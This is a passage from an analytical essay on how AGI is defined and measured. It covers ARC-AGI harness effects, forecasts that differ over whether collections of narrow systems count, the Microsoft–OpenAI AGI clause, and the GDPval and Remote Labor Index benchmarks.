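This system scored 72.9% at a cost of $38.99 per puzzle, the highest verified result when Land published it in February 2026. The best single models, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, scored 54.2% and 54.0%. Scoring only single models would have understated what people could already do with them by almost 19 percentage points.

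The models worked independently, and the judges brought their answers together. Every model attempted the entire puzzle, so the system mostly helped by making it more likely that at least one answer was right. The judges then had to find that answer, which was often not the most common one. On the public puzzles, they solved seven more test items than a majority vote would have, for 13% of the total cost. This suggests that most of the lead over single models came from making many varied attempts. The result is weak evidence about narrow systems because the models were already general and a single model with the same budget might have closed some of the gap.

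Purpose-built systems are closer to narrow AI. ARC Prize reports that the best entry in its 2025 competition scored 24% on a different hidden set of puzzles, at 20 cents per puzzle. That is about a third of Land's score at roughly a two-hundredth of the cost, although competition entries had to run on limited computing power.

A composite system can lose its lead quickly. In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, Berman recalls that his system took first place on the original ARC-AGI test in December 2024 with 53.6%. OpenAI's o3 preview beat it easily two weeks later. Whether a composite system or a single model looks closer to AGI may depend on when they are compared.

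### One model and two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, uses small turn-based games with no instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so trying everything at random gets a low score.

Early scores on ARC-AGI-3 were very low. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 7.8%, and its developers wondered why a model that had solved open problems in mathematics was so bad at simple games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only a record of past moves and brief notes. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. As a result, the model kept having to work out the game again.

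OpenAI then changed two settings so that the harness kept the model's reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

ARC Prize now runs models in two ways. Its Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed, so that hidden reasoning survives from one request to the next and the system condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, gives these results for different amounts of reasoning:

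| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The headline scores are 62.7% and 99.9%, and the higher one cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Changing the harness affected the score more than changing the amount of reasoning. Even with reasoning turned off, Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter than in its best Standard result.

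ARC Prize uses the Standard score to compare models from different companies, because they all face the same conditions. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only its own notes. Many news reports ignored the distinction between the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that outlets, including TNW itself, had compared Astra's 99.9% in the Provider Adapter with Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% in the Standard harness and Sol's 7.8%, which is still an eightfold increase.

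Others have since reported high scores with their own software. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, says Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% using it, compared with an official score of 30.16%. This self-reported figure needs independent checking before anyone treats it as comparable with ARC Prize's results. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals and are far simpler than the real world.

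### The case for scoring models alone

A harness can contain a great deal of human intelligence. ARC Prize demonstrated this with its own entry on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, a separate list for custom systems. It built as much human knowledge as it could into an agent's harness, and the agent scored 95.3% on the public games in April 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% under official testing. The two tests used different games, but the gap is so large that most of the credit must belong to the people who wrote the harness.

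If engineers study a game and build what they learn into a system, a high score shows that the engineers understood the game, and the system might be useless at anything else. The same problem arises with a collection of narrow systems, because its developers may have chosen the specialists after seeing the list of tasks. Giving every model the same simple harness makes it much harder for developers to help in this way, and it shows which weaknesses remain in the model. Hendrycks and colleagues distrust search tools and long records as substitutes for memory because they can hide such weaknesses.

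Tools raise a related difficulty. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat and one to predict where patrols would move. ARC Prize regards these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers could not run code. But Astra wrote the tools itself. They resemble the narrow services in Drexler's model, with a general model developing new ones, so it would be wrong to credit the general ability to the narrow programs.

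### The case for scoring whole systems

No test can measure a model entirely on its own, because something has to pass it the questions and record the answers. OpenAI's strongest argument is that the supposedly neutral harness handicapped its model by deleting reasoning that the model was trained to keep. A person who lost every thought after each move would also do badly at these games, and few people would call the score a fair measure of intelligence. The Provider Adapter mainly preserves what Astra has already worked out, and it gives Astra no facts about the games and no other AI to consult.

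Users also buy whole systems. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding product Codex already retain reasoning and summarise long conversations, so a score without these features applies to a product that hardly anyone uses. If the purpose is to warn people about what AI can do, the higher score with these features is more relevant, and testing only individual models could miss a collection that is general even though none of its members is. Morris and colleagues' rule that only capabilities matter also gives no reason to exclude a system for having several parts.

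It seems useful to distinguish a harness made for many tasks from one made for a particular test. OpenAI's two settings serve millions of different conversations, while ARC Prize's human-designed harness serves a set of games. Testers could therefore let developers submit any system, including a large collection of specialists with an orchestrator, but require them to hand it over before seeing the tasks. Developers could not add specialists, rewrite instructions or choose which specialist to use once the test began. Some tasks would need several abilities at once, and some would be of kinds nobody had planned for.

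A collection that passed under those conditions could reasonably be considered one general system. To find out where the generality came from, testers could run it once without its specialists and once with a fixed program replacing its orchestrator.

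## Five forecasts and whether a collection of systems would satisfy them

Anyone who forecasts AGI has to say what would count as its arrival, and so has to decide, like a tester, what to treat as one system. Well-documented forecasts differ considerably on this. Their dates are also decades apart, partly because the forecasters disagree about how fast AI is improving and partly because they are predicting different events.

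### A unified system

One of the most widely quoted AGI dates comes from a website where anyone can forecast future events and revise the forecast at any time. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) requires an AI system that can do four things:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio with it and try hard to tell it from a person
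- assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, if somebody supplies the robotic hardware
- answer exam questions in dozens of subjects, averaging at least 90%, with at least 75% in each subject
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site, requires the same system to do all four tasks. It defines an AI system as "a single unified software system". The system should be able to explain how it reached an answer, for example, or name the parts of the car it is building and report its progress. A system "cobbled together" from sub-systems that specialise in such tasks doesn't count.

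Four unconnected systems, one for each task, would therefore fail even with perfect scores. The robot could build the car, but the system that passed the Turing test would have no information about what the robot was doing. Having a person carry messages between them wouldn't help, because the unified system has to be software.

Software-linked systems are harder to judge. Suppose an orchestrator sends the robot's camera images to a language model, which outputs the names of the parts and how much work is left. The system behaves as the question requires, but somebody assembled it from specialised components. The rule seems meant to exclude a system that developers assemble just to pass these four tasks. If the same orchestrator could also keep the kitchenware firm's accounts and plan its new shop, it would much more plausibly count as one system. Specialised components that form during training,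 as in the translation network Drexler cited, shouldn't matter, since they belong to a single model.

In practice, the decision may depend on what developers reveal. A credible statement from a developer can settle the question without a public demonstration, but developers may prefer not to explain how the system works internally.

In late October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was 8 November 2030. A quarter of the probability fell before late March 2028 and a quarter after October 2036. Since February 2025, the median had moved only seven months later, but the range covering the middle half of the probability had narrowed from about eleven and a half years to eight and a half.

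An easier Metaculus question, about a "weakly general" system, has a median of September 2027. It also requires a single unified system, so the three-year difference presumably comes from the other question's harder tasks. Even those tasks are short, so a system could pass all four and still be unable to manage a six-month project. The 2030 date is therefore not a forecast of when AI could replace most office workers.

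### A product that outperforms professionals

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of a panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. They answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026. For them, AGI meant "a commercially available AI system" that meets two conditions:

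- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The word "every" makes this very demanding. A system that could do 99% of the tasks in most occupations but only 85% of an actuary's would fail. The cost limit is more generous, since the AI may cost up to $1,000 for a report that takes $200 of an analyst's time. The AI is compared with professionals as they performed in 2025, so any later improvement they make with the help of AI doesn't raise the standard.

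The definition doesn't require a unified system. A company could sell one subscription to a thousand specialists coordinated by an orchestrator, and that would reasonably count as one commercially available system. A bundle of silos, with no orchestrator, has a weaker claim. It might cover many separate tasks if customers chose the right specialist for each request. But the occupations include project managers and chief executives, who spend much of their time combining other people's work. Without anything to combine its outputs, the bundle would probably fall well short of 90% of a project manager's tasks.

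Systems linked by people fail for the same reason. If a manager has to carry results from one specialist system to another and notice what is missing, the AI hasn't outperformed managers. The definition covers every occupation, so it implicitly requires composition.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

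The 2050 date assumes that the panel agrees this century, so quoting it alone leaves out the 20% chance that the panel doesn't. Combining the two medians gives about a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, assuming the conditional chance rises steadily between the published dates. This is a rough calculation, because combining the medians of two separate answers may not give any one expert's view.

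A footnote in the same post defines the arrival of AGI differently, as the first year when a commercial system outperforms the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This sets a higher standard of performance than the 90th percentile, but the vast majority of all tasks is an easier requirement than 90% of the tasks in every occupation. The footnote has no cost limit and doesn't mention the panel's agreement. A system that outperformed everyone on the vast majority of these tasks but couldn't do an actuary's work would satisfy the footnote and fail the main definition. Anyone who quotes the 2050 date with the footnote's wording is therefore describing a different event from the one forecast.

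### Every task and every occupation

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers when high-level machine intelligence will exist. The group defines this as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", as quoted by Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts from a 2022 tournament.

The word "unaided" excludes systems linked by people. The plural "machines" allows for a collection, and a large enough set of silos might satisfy this definition, since each task needs only one machine that can do it. That depends on how large a task can be. A silo can check a label against a given rule, but if opening a shop abroad also counts as a task, a single machine or a linked group has to combine all the steps without human help. Two researchers who agree about the technology could therefore give different dates.

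AI Impacts also asks when every occupation will be fully automatable, meaning that developers could build machines to do each one better and more cheaply than people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that in 2023 the median date for every task was 2047. The date for every occupation was 2116, 69 years later.

The two dates are hard to reconcile. If machines can do every task, they can do the tasks that make up any occupation, so full automation of occupations should be possible no later than that. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats the difference as a framing effect, meaning that people answer the same question differently when it is worded another way.

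The two sets of questions differed in ways that could have affected the answers. Only the researchers asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations had to start by considering particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and then suggest a job that would be among the last to be automated. This may have made them think of the jobs that are hardest to automate.

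Researchers may also have read "task" as something small and "occupation" as all of a person's work, including deciding what to do next. If so, the earlier date is closer to a forecast of coverage and the later one to a forecast of composition. But the questions differed in too many other ways to conclude that researchers expect composition to take 69 years longer.

The newest results come from an AI Impacts survey conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median date is now 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation. The gap has shrunk to 56 years, and AI Impacts still doesn't know why it is so large. Only about 10% of the invited researchers took part, leaving 1,580 responses to analyse. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish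 less at the conferences and in the journal that AI Impacts recruited from.

The question about occupations is easier for separate systems to satisfy than it first appears, because it concerns whether machines could take over each occupation, not all of them at once. A silo that did everything an accountant does would count for accountancy, even if people still did every other job.

### An essay that counts narrow systems and economic effects

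In 2023, the foundation Open Philanthropy held an essay contest that included the question of how likely AGI was by 2043. One entry put the chance at 13.86% and explicitly allowed AGI to be a suite of narrow systems. The entry accepted that such a suite might not be general or intelligent as a whole, but argued that building narrow systems able to run businesses and make complex decisions would take about as much technical progress as building a single general one.

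The essay also counts certain effects on the world as AGI:

- World output grows by about 6% a year and continues to do so outside depressions and temporary booms. The essay puts the average since 1900 at 4%.
- Employment in any large sector falls by at least 40%.
- World output stops growing, or shrinks, for a long period.

At 4% a year, the world economy doubles in about 18 years, and at 6% it doubles in about 12. This is a large change, but according to the essay, growth came close to 6% several times in the past 75 years, so the growth has to last.

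These thresholds don't depend on what connects the systems. If scientists and managers made all the connections, as they do in drug discovery, and the world economy then grew at 6% for decades, the systems would meet the growth condition. Separate systems could meet the employment condition even more easily. A narrow system that drove lorries well enough might eliminate 40% of the jobs in road transport without exchanging anything with another AI system.

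Machines with no intelligence could do the same. The essay's historical comparison is with farming, which employed more than half of all workers in leading countries around 1750 and less than 5% by 2000. Tractors caused much of that decline. A long depression or a war could satisfy the no-growth condition, so someone would still have to show that AI caused the change.

AGI could also exist without growth reaching the threshold. On Metaculus, 35 forecasters gave a median of 7.41% for world growth five years after AGI, with a 25% chance that it would be below 3.38%. On a similar question, 28 forecasters expected 39.7% of the American population of working age and above to be employed by then, compared with around 60% in recent years. These groups are small, but their forecasts suggest that AGI could arrive years before its economic effects. The weak links in drug development are one reason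 to take that possibility seriously.

### Where the 13.86% comes from

The essay starts from forecasts by Joseph Carlsmith, Ajeya Cotra, Holden Karnofsky and Tom Davidson, and scales each to 2043 in a straight line. Cotra, for instance, gave a 50% chance by 2040, which is 18 years from 2022. Twenty-one years takes us to 2043, so her figure becomes 50% × 21/18, or 58.3%. The author gives Carlsmith twice as much weight as each of the others:

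0.4 × 21.9% + 0.2 × 58.3% + 0.2 × 13.5% + 0.2 × 8.2% = 24.8%

This base rate is fragile. Cotra's forecast accounts for nearly half of it despite having only a fifth of the weight, and extending the same straight line would raise her probability to 100% by 2058. By the essay's formula, Carlsmith's figure should be 22.8%, though correcting it hardly changes the result.

The author then makes a separate estimate of 10.21% from 28 scenarios, such as a robot that can cook or a deep recession. Each scenario has odds, a weight and a plus or minus sign. The odds and weights vary at random between half and double their listed values, up to a limit of 100%, in 100,000 draws. The final figure gives the base rate a quarter of the weight:

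0.25 × 24.8% + 0.75 × 10.21% = 13.86%

Equal weights would have given 17.5%, and reversing the weights would have given 21.2%. The essay gives its own scenarios more weight on the ground that they include labour, investment and government, whereas the earlier forecasts concentrated on technical progress. That is a sensible reason, but it doesn't show that a weight of 0.75 is better than 0.6.

### Twenty narrow systems and the job of joining them

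One of the 28 scenarios, "More nAIs (narrow AIs) are required for AGI", is about the weak claim. It has odds of 16.8% and a weight of 0.6. Only one scenario has a higher weight. The appendix derives the odds in two stages.

It first supposes that AGI needs five new narrow systems. It estimates an 80% chance that developers build them in time, an 80% chance that joining them is technically possible, and a 25% chance of the right "environment", meaning that one company, agency or state owns all the systems or can get access to them. Multiplying these gives a 16% chance that all three conditions are met.

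But developers may build the wrong five. The author therefore supposes that they have to build twenty to get the five that matter, which is less likely:

60% × 80% × 35% = 16.8%

The chance of building the systems has fallen from 80% to 60%, but the total has gone up because the chance of the right environment has risen from 25% to 35%. The appendix calls this increase a "boost" without explaining it. If the environment figure had stayed at 25%, the total would have been 12%.

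Most of the difficulty is in joining the systems. If the twenty systems could do the work as silos, the last two factors would disappear and the odds would be 60%, more than three times as high. So even an essay unusually favorable to narrow systems gives little support to the strong claim. The essay also points out that a company may refuse to let a rival's software use its best specialist, an obstacle that better orchestrators wouldn't remove. Standards such as MCP have made joining systems technically easier since 2023, but they don't determine who gets access.

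The weight of 0.6 is harder to interpret. The essay gives reasons for making it fairly high but no measurement to support it. One simple way to combine the scenarios is to multiply each one's probability by its weight, add the results for favourable scenarios, subtract those for unfavourable ones, and divide by the total weight. This gives about 7.5% from the listed values and about 9% with the random draws, so the essay probably used something similar. If so, the calculation doesn't follow the rules of probability, because making every unfavourable scenario certain and leaving the rest unchanged would give a chance of about minus 9%.

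The published range is also puzzling. Combining the low and high scenario estimates, 5.14% and 15.23%, with a base rate of 24.8% gives a range of 10.1% to 17.6%. The essay reports 6.98% to 20.67%, so the base rate must have varied too. The weights show what the author considered important, and a reader who disagrees can change them. But they don't justify reporting the result to two decimal places, and it is probably best read as "unlikely, but far from negligible".

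### Ten steps that all have to succeed

In the same contest, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, arrived at 0.4%, about a thirty-fifth of the other essay's figure. They multiply the chances of ten steps, each of which assumes that the earlier ones have succeeded:

| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Invent the algorithms | 60% |
| Find a way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% |
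| Bring running costs below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Greatly expand chip and power production | 46% |
| Avoid derailment by regulation | 70% |
| Avoid delay caused by AI itself | 90% |
| Avoid derailment by war | 70% |
| Avoid derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| Avoid derailment by severe depressions | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Ten steps with an 80% chance each would give a combined chance of only 10.7%. They defend the method by saying they chose steps broad enough to cover many routes to AGI and estimated each probability assuming the earlier steps had succeeded. For example, they think war would become more likely if AGI were close.

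Much of the difference between the two essays' forecasts comes from what each counts as AGI. The contest described AGI as AI that can quickly and affordably be trained for nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders take this to require systems, including robots, to be in large-scale use by 2043, and they exclude "cheap but uneven AGI". The other essay accepts any one of several outcomes, including the loss of 40% of the jobs in one sector.

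A collection of specialists linked by software could meet their definition if it did nearly all the work at the right price. It might also make some of the ten steps easier. Their cost estimate assumes that AGI will probably need between a ten-thousandth and ten thousand times the computing power of a human brain. A network of small specialists might need much less, because only the ones in use have to run. Raising the chance of meeting the cost step from 16% to 80% would bring the overall probability to 2%. If separately trained specialists also made the learning step unnecessary, it would be 5%. This is more than ten times the original estimate but still well below 13.86%, because the steps involving robots, chips and possible derailments remain.

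The contest judges' estimates ranged from about 10% to 45%, so 13.86% was near the bottom of their range and 0.4% was far below it.

### Why the dates are so far apart

Three of the forecasts give the date by which the chance reaches 50%, so we convert them to chances by 2043, the date the contest essays use. The Metaculus forecast implies more than 75%. AI Impacts' date for every task implies slightly more than 50%, and its date for every occupation implies less than 50%. The panel's figures imply about 27%, if we again assume a steady rise between the published dates. The two essays give 13.86% and 0.4%.

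The requirement for unity is not the main cause of this spread. Metaculus has the strictest rule about unity and the earliest date, and removing that rule could only leave its date the same or make it earlier. The later dates must come from other differences.

Hadshar's post shows that the same forecasters can give very different probabilities when the event is defined by economic growth instead of labour. After the 2022 tournament, 78 superforecasters gave a median 13% chance that by 2070 cheap AI would fully substitute for human labour, or cause a comparably profound change. They gave only 3.8% for world output rising in a single year to 15% above its previous record. For the same two events, the experts gave 25% and 16%.

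The choice of forecasters matters about as much. At the end of October 2022, groups answering nearly the same question gave medians up to 20 years apart. The Metaculus median was 2040. Tournament participants answered a version that also required a unified system but replaced the model car with an old video game. The experts' median was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060.

Forecasts also go out of date quickly. The Metaculus median moved from 2040 to 2030 in little more than two years, and the AI Impacts answers are from December 2024. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the past 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, but that AI experts had underestimated it too. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expected the best model at the end of 2026 to manage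 software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% reliability, but METR announced a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. This is a reason to suspect that the panel's 2050 date is too late, though underestimating progress on software tasks doesn't prove that the panel is wrong about every occupation.

Several smaller differences also make the forecasts harder to compare. The panel allows AI to cost five times as much as people, while AI Impacts requires it to be cheaper. Metaculus and AI Impacts include physical work, which the panel leaves out. The panel's date depends on most of its members agreeing that AGI exists, which could take years after a suitable system goes on sale. The method of summarising forecasts matters too. Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question has shown an expected date of 2036, but this is an average, which a few very late possibilities can pull well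 past the median.

None of these forecasts shows how many years the unity requirement adds. To find out, someone would have to put the same question to the same forecasters twice, once with the rule against cobbled-together systems and once without it. As things stand, we can say only which collections each definition would accept:

| Forecast | Result | Silos | Linked by people | Linked by software |
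|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | November 2030 | No | No | Only if they work as one broad system |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 2050 (experts), if it happens before 2100 | Very unlikely, because some jobs consist of combining work | No | Yes, if sold as one system |
| AI Impacts, every task | 2042 | Possibly, if tasks are small | No | Yes |
| AI Impacts, every occupation | 2098 | Possibly, one occupation at a time | No | Yes |
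| Contest essay that admits narrow systems | 13.86% by 2043 | Yes, if they cause large enough job losses | Yes, if the economic effects are large enough | Yes |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 0.4% by 2043 | Very unlikely | No, if people still do much of the work | Yes, if cheap and widely used |

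## Profit and paid work as measures of AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI using the plural "systems", which leaves open whether a collection of narrow systems could qualify. For nearly seven years, OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft included versions of that definition, so a great deal of money could have depended on the answer.

### The AGI clause

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would cover its computing costs by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. The licence would exclude AGI. The companies' contract became public in 2026 as evidence in Elon Musk's court case against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

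The contract therefore requires a single system, while the charter refers to several. An orchestrator with a hundred specialists might still count as one system, but a set of unconnected systems would be hard to describe as one, no matter how much of the world's work it covered. Both documents also require autonomy, which makes systems that people have to connect less likely to qualify.

VentureBeat reported that the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI. Microsoft's licence wouldn't cover an AGI system, so OpenAI could weaken Microsoft's rights on its own by declaring AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI would do so too early.

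A later agreement, from 2023, seems to have added a financial condition. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 report by the news site The Information, based on documents OpenAI had given to investors. According to the report, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* adds that the systems had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work.

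Separate narrow products could meet the profit condition. Twenty unconnected products that each earned $5 billion over their lifetimes would reach $100 billion, and a single narrow system that was extremely good at placing advertisements could do the same. The kitchenware firm would pay for its translator, forecaster and scheduler whether an orchestrator or a manager linked them, and OpenAI's profit could be the same in both cases. Any requirement for generality therefore has to come from the other condition, about outperforming people.

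A profit requirement could also delay a declaration of AGI for reasons unrelated to AI. The Decoder noted that OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. If competition forced prices down to cost, even a system that could do everyone's job might never earn its developer $100 billion. The reported wording requires only the ability to generate the profits, so OpenAI might not have had to wait until it had earned them, but it would have needed a convincing forecast of prices, costs and competitors.

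The condition makes more sense as a commercial term. It let the early investors collect their full return before OpenAI could cite AGI as grounds for changing the deal, and profit is easier to measure than intelligence.

### From an expert panel to a fixed date

In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft (2025) explains what depended on the panel:

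- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032, even if the panel verified AGI before then.

The panel could have asked whether a collection of AI systems worked as one system, but the announcement gave no criteria for the panel's decision. In February 2026, the companies said the contractual definition hadn't changed, as Willison notes. The panel may therefore have had to apply the profit condition. If so, AI experts would have been assessing a business forecast.

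The companies changed the agreement again on 27 April 2026. OpenAI (2026) says its payments to Microsoft will now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but other companies can now have one too. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead* (Field, 2026) reports the same and says there is no longer a panel. This reading seems right, since a fixed date and a cap now determine when the payments end, as the AGI clause once did. No collection of products, connected or not, can end the payments early by qualifying as AGI.

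Leaders of both companies had already expressed doubts about the term. The Decoder quotes Altman calling AGI "not a super useful term" and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissing self-declared AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". By March 2025, OpenAI described the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. That is a reasonable view of the technology, but it is hard to use in a contract whose terms have to change on a particular day.

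### Paid tasks and paid projects

Profit lags behind capability and depends on prices, so some researchers test AI directly on work that people do for pay. These tests measure capability, but on tasks chosen for their economic importance. One is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which is built from separate tasks. It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. Within each sector, the researchers chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages.

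Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the AI's product with the professional's. The experts weren't told which was which, but they may sometimes have recognized the AI's writing style.

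In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) used whole projects instead. Most came from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, who sold the researchers work they had already done for clients. The 240 projects include animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and three evaluators decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept its work and whether it is at least as good as the freelancer's.

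| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | One specified task | A whole freelance project |
| Number graded | 220 | 240 |
| Median time for a person | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Standard | Experts rate it equal to or better than a professional's work | A client would accept it, and it is at least as good as the freelancer's |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
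| GPT-5 at launch | 39.0% | 1.7% |

Both sets of results date from 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since, so the results are a poor guide to what AI can do today. They are still useful for comparing the tests, because GPT-5 was tested on both, although with different software around it. On the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5 completed four of the 240 projects (1.7%), and the leading agent, Manus, completed six (2.5%). Freelancers had charged $1,720 for those six projects and $143,991 for all 240, so Manus completed only 1.2% of the work by value.

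### Why GPT-5's score fell from 39% to 1.7%

Length might explain a good deal of the difference. Suppose a project is just several GDPval tasks in a row, all of which have to succeed, and GPT-5 has a 39% chance at each. Using the median times, a project is about 2.3 tasks long, and the chance of finishing it is

0.39<sup>2.3</sup> ≈ 11%

The average project takes 28.9 hours. Patwardhan and colleagues give two averages for the GDPval tasks, 9.5 and 6.7 hours. A project is therefore as long as about three tasks or just over four, which lowers the chance of success to 6% or 2%. The 2% figure is close to GPT-5's real score, but the result changes so much with the average used that it can't establish that length is the whole explanation. Patwardhan and colleagues do find that models win less often on longer tasks.

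This calculation covers only one part of composition, the way errors build up over several steps. It assumes that the steps always fit together. Mazeika and colleagues provide some evidence about whether they do, from the reasons evaluators gave in about 400 evaluations. Some deliverables had more than one problem:

- 45.6% were of poor quality.
- 35.7% were incomplete.
- 17.6% had corrupted files.
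- 14.8% had inconsistencies between files.

Inconsistency is the clearest failure of composition. In some projects, a house looked different from one 3D view to the next, although each view might have been acceptable alone. Incomplete work is harder to classify. An agent that omits a file may have lost track of the project, but an agent that delivers eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes may have had a tool that makes only short clips.

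On these figures, composition was a smaller problem than low quality, but the figures may understate composition problems. An evaluator who can't open a file, or who finds a childlike drawing instead of an illustration, already has enough reason to reject the project and may not check whether its parts are consistent with each other.

Results also depend on the file formats and types of work involved. The agents' few successes on the Remote Labor Index were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts, but the index also has many projects in harder formats, such as 3D models and video. Even on GDPval, over half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced had stray black squares, a formatting problem that had little to do with intelligence or integration. Better instructions removed the squares and, together with changes to the software around the model, raised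 GPT-5's win rate by about five percentage points.

Grading probably explains less, because GDPval's standard is strict. Other experts reviewed a sample of the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, and most often rated its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They rated only about 29% as bad or catastrophic. If that sample is typical, GPT-5's work was unfit for use in about 18% of all tasks (29% of the 61% it lost). Its GDPval score would therefore have been well above 39% if graders had judged only whether the work was usable.

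Agreement between graders doesn't help much in choosing between the tests. Evaluators on the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval's experts, but nearly every project on the Index fails, which makes agreement easier.

### What both tests leave out

GDPval is closer to a measure of coverage. A collection of separate narrow systems could do well on it if it had a good specialist for each kind of task and somebody sent each task to the right one. The Remote Labor Index is closer to a measure of composition. The same collection would struggle to make a video game, because the code, graphics and sound have to fit together.

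But even the Remote Labor Index leaves out much of what a connecting manager does. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve teamwork or talking to the client, and they made sure each brief contained enough information to finish the job. GDPval also gives the full context. If either test included the kitchenware firm's expansion, the instructions would probably mention the safety labels, so the test wouldn't show whether the AI could have noticed the rule on its own.

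An experiment by Patwardhan and colleagues comes closer to this. They shortened GDPval's requests to an average of 42% of their original length by removing details such as where to find particular data or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse and had particular trouble working out the missing context. This suggests that part of its ordinary score depended on people having already defined the job, though even with the shorter requests it didn't have to discover that the job existed.

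A better way to isolate composition would be to split each freelance project into steps and test an agent twice, once starting each step from the freelancer's finished work on the earlier steps and once building on its own work. An agent that could do each step from the freelancer's work but couldn't finish the project alone would have a problem with composition. If it failed the individual steps even with the freelancer's work, the problem would be the difficulty of the steps or the file formats.

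### More code and fewer extra releases

A similar gap appears in real software development. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but raised the number of finished versions released to users by only 30%. If both figures applied to the same developers, each release would involve more than twice as much coding activity as before.

A lack of integration is a plausible explanation. Before a release, someone has to decide what the program should do, review the new code and check that it works with the rest. If AI mainly speeds up writing code, the other steps limit how quickly software is released, as clinical trials limit how quickly drugs are developed.

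There are other explanations, some of which are less discouraging:

- Each release may contain more improvements than before, so counting releases would understate the benefit.
- Developers may use AI for experiments, tests and internal tools that never become releases.
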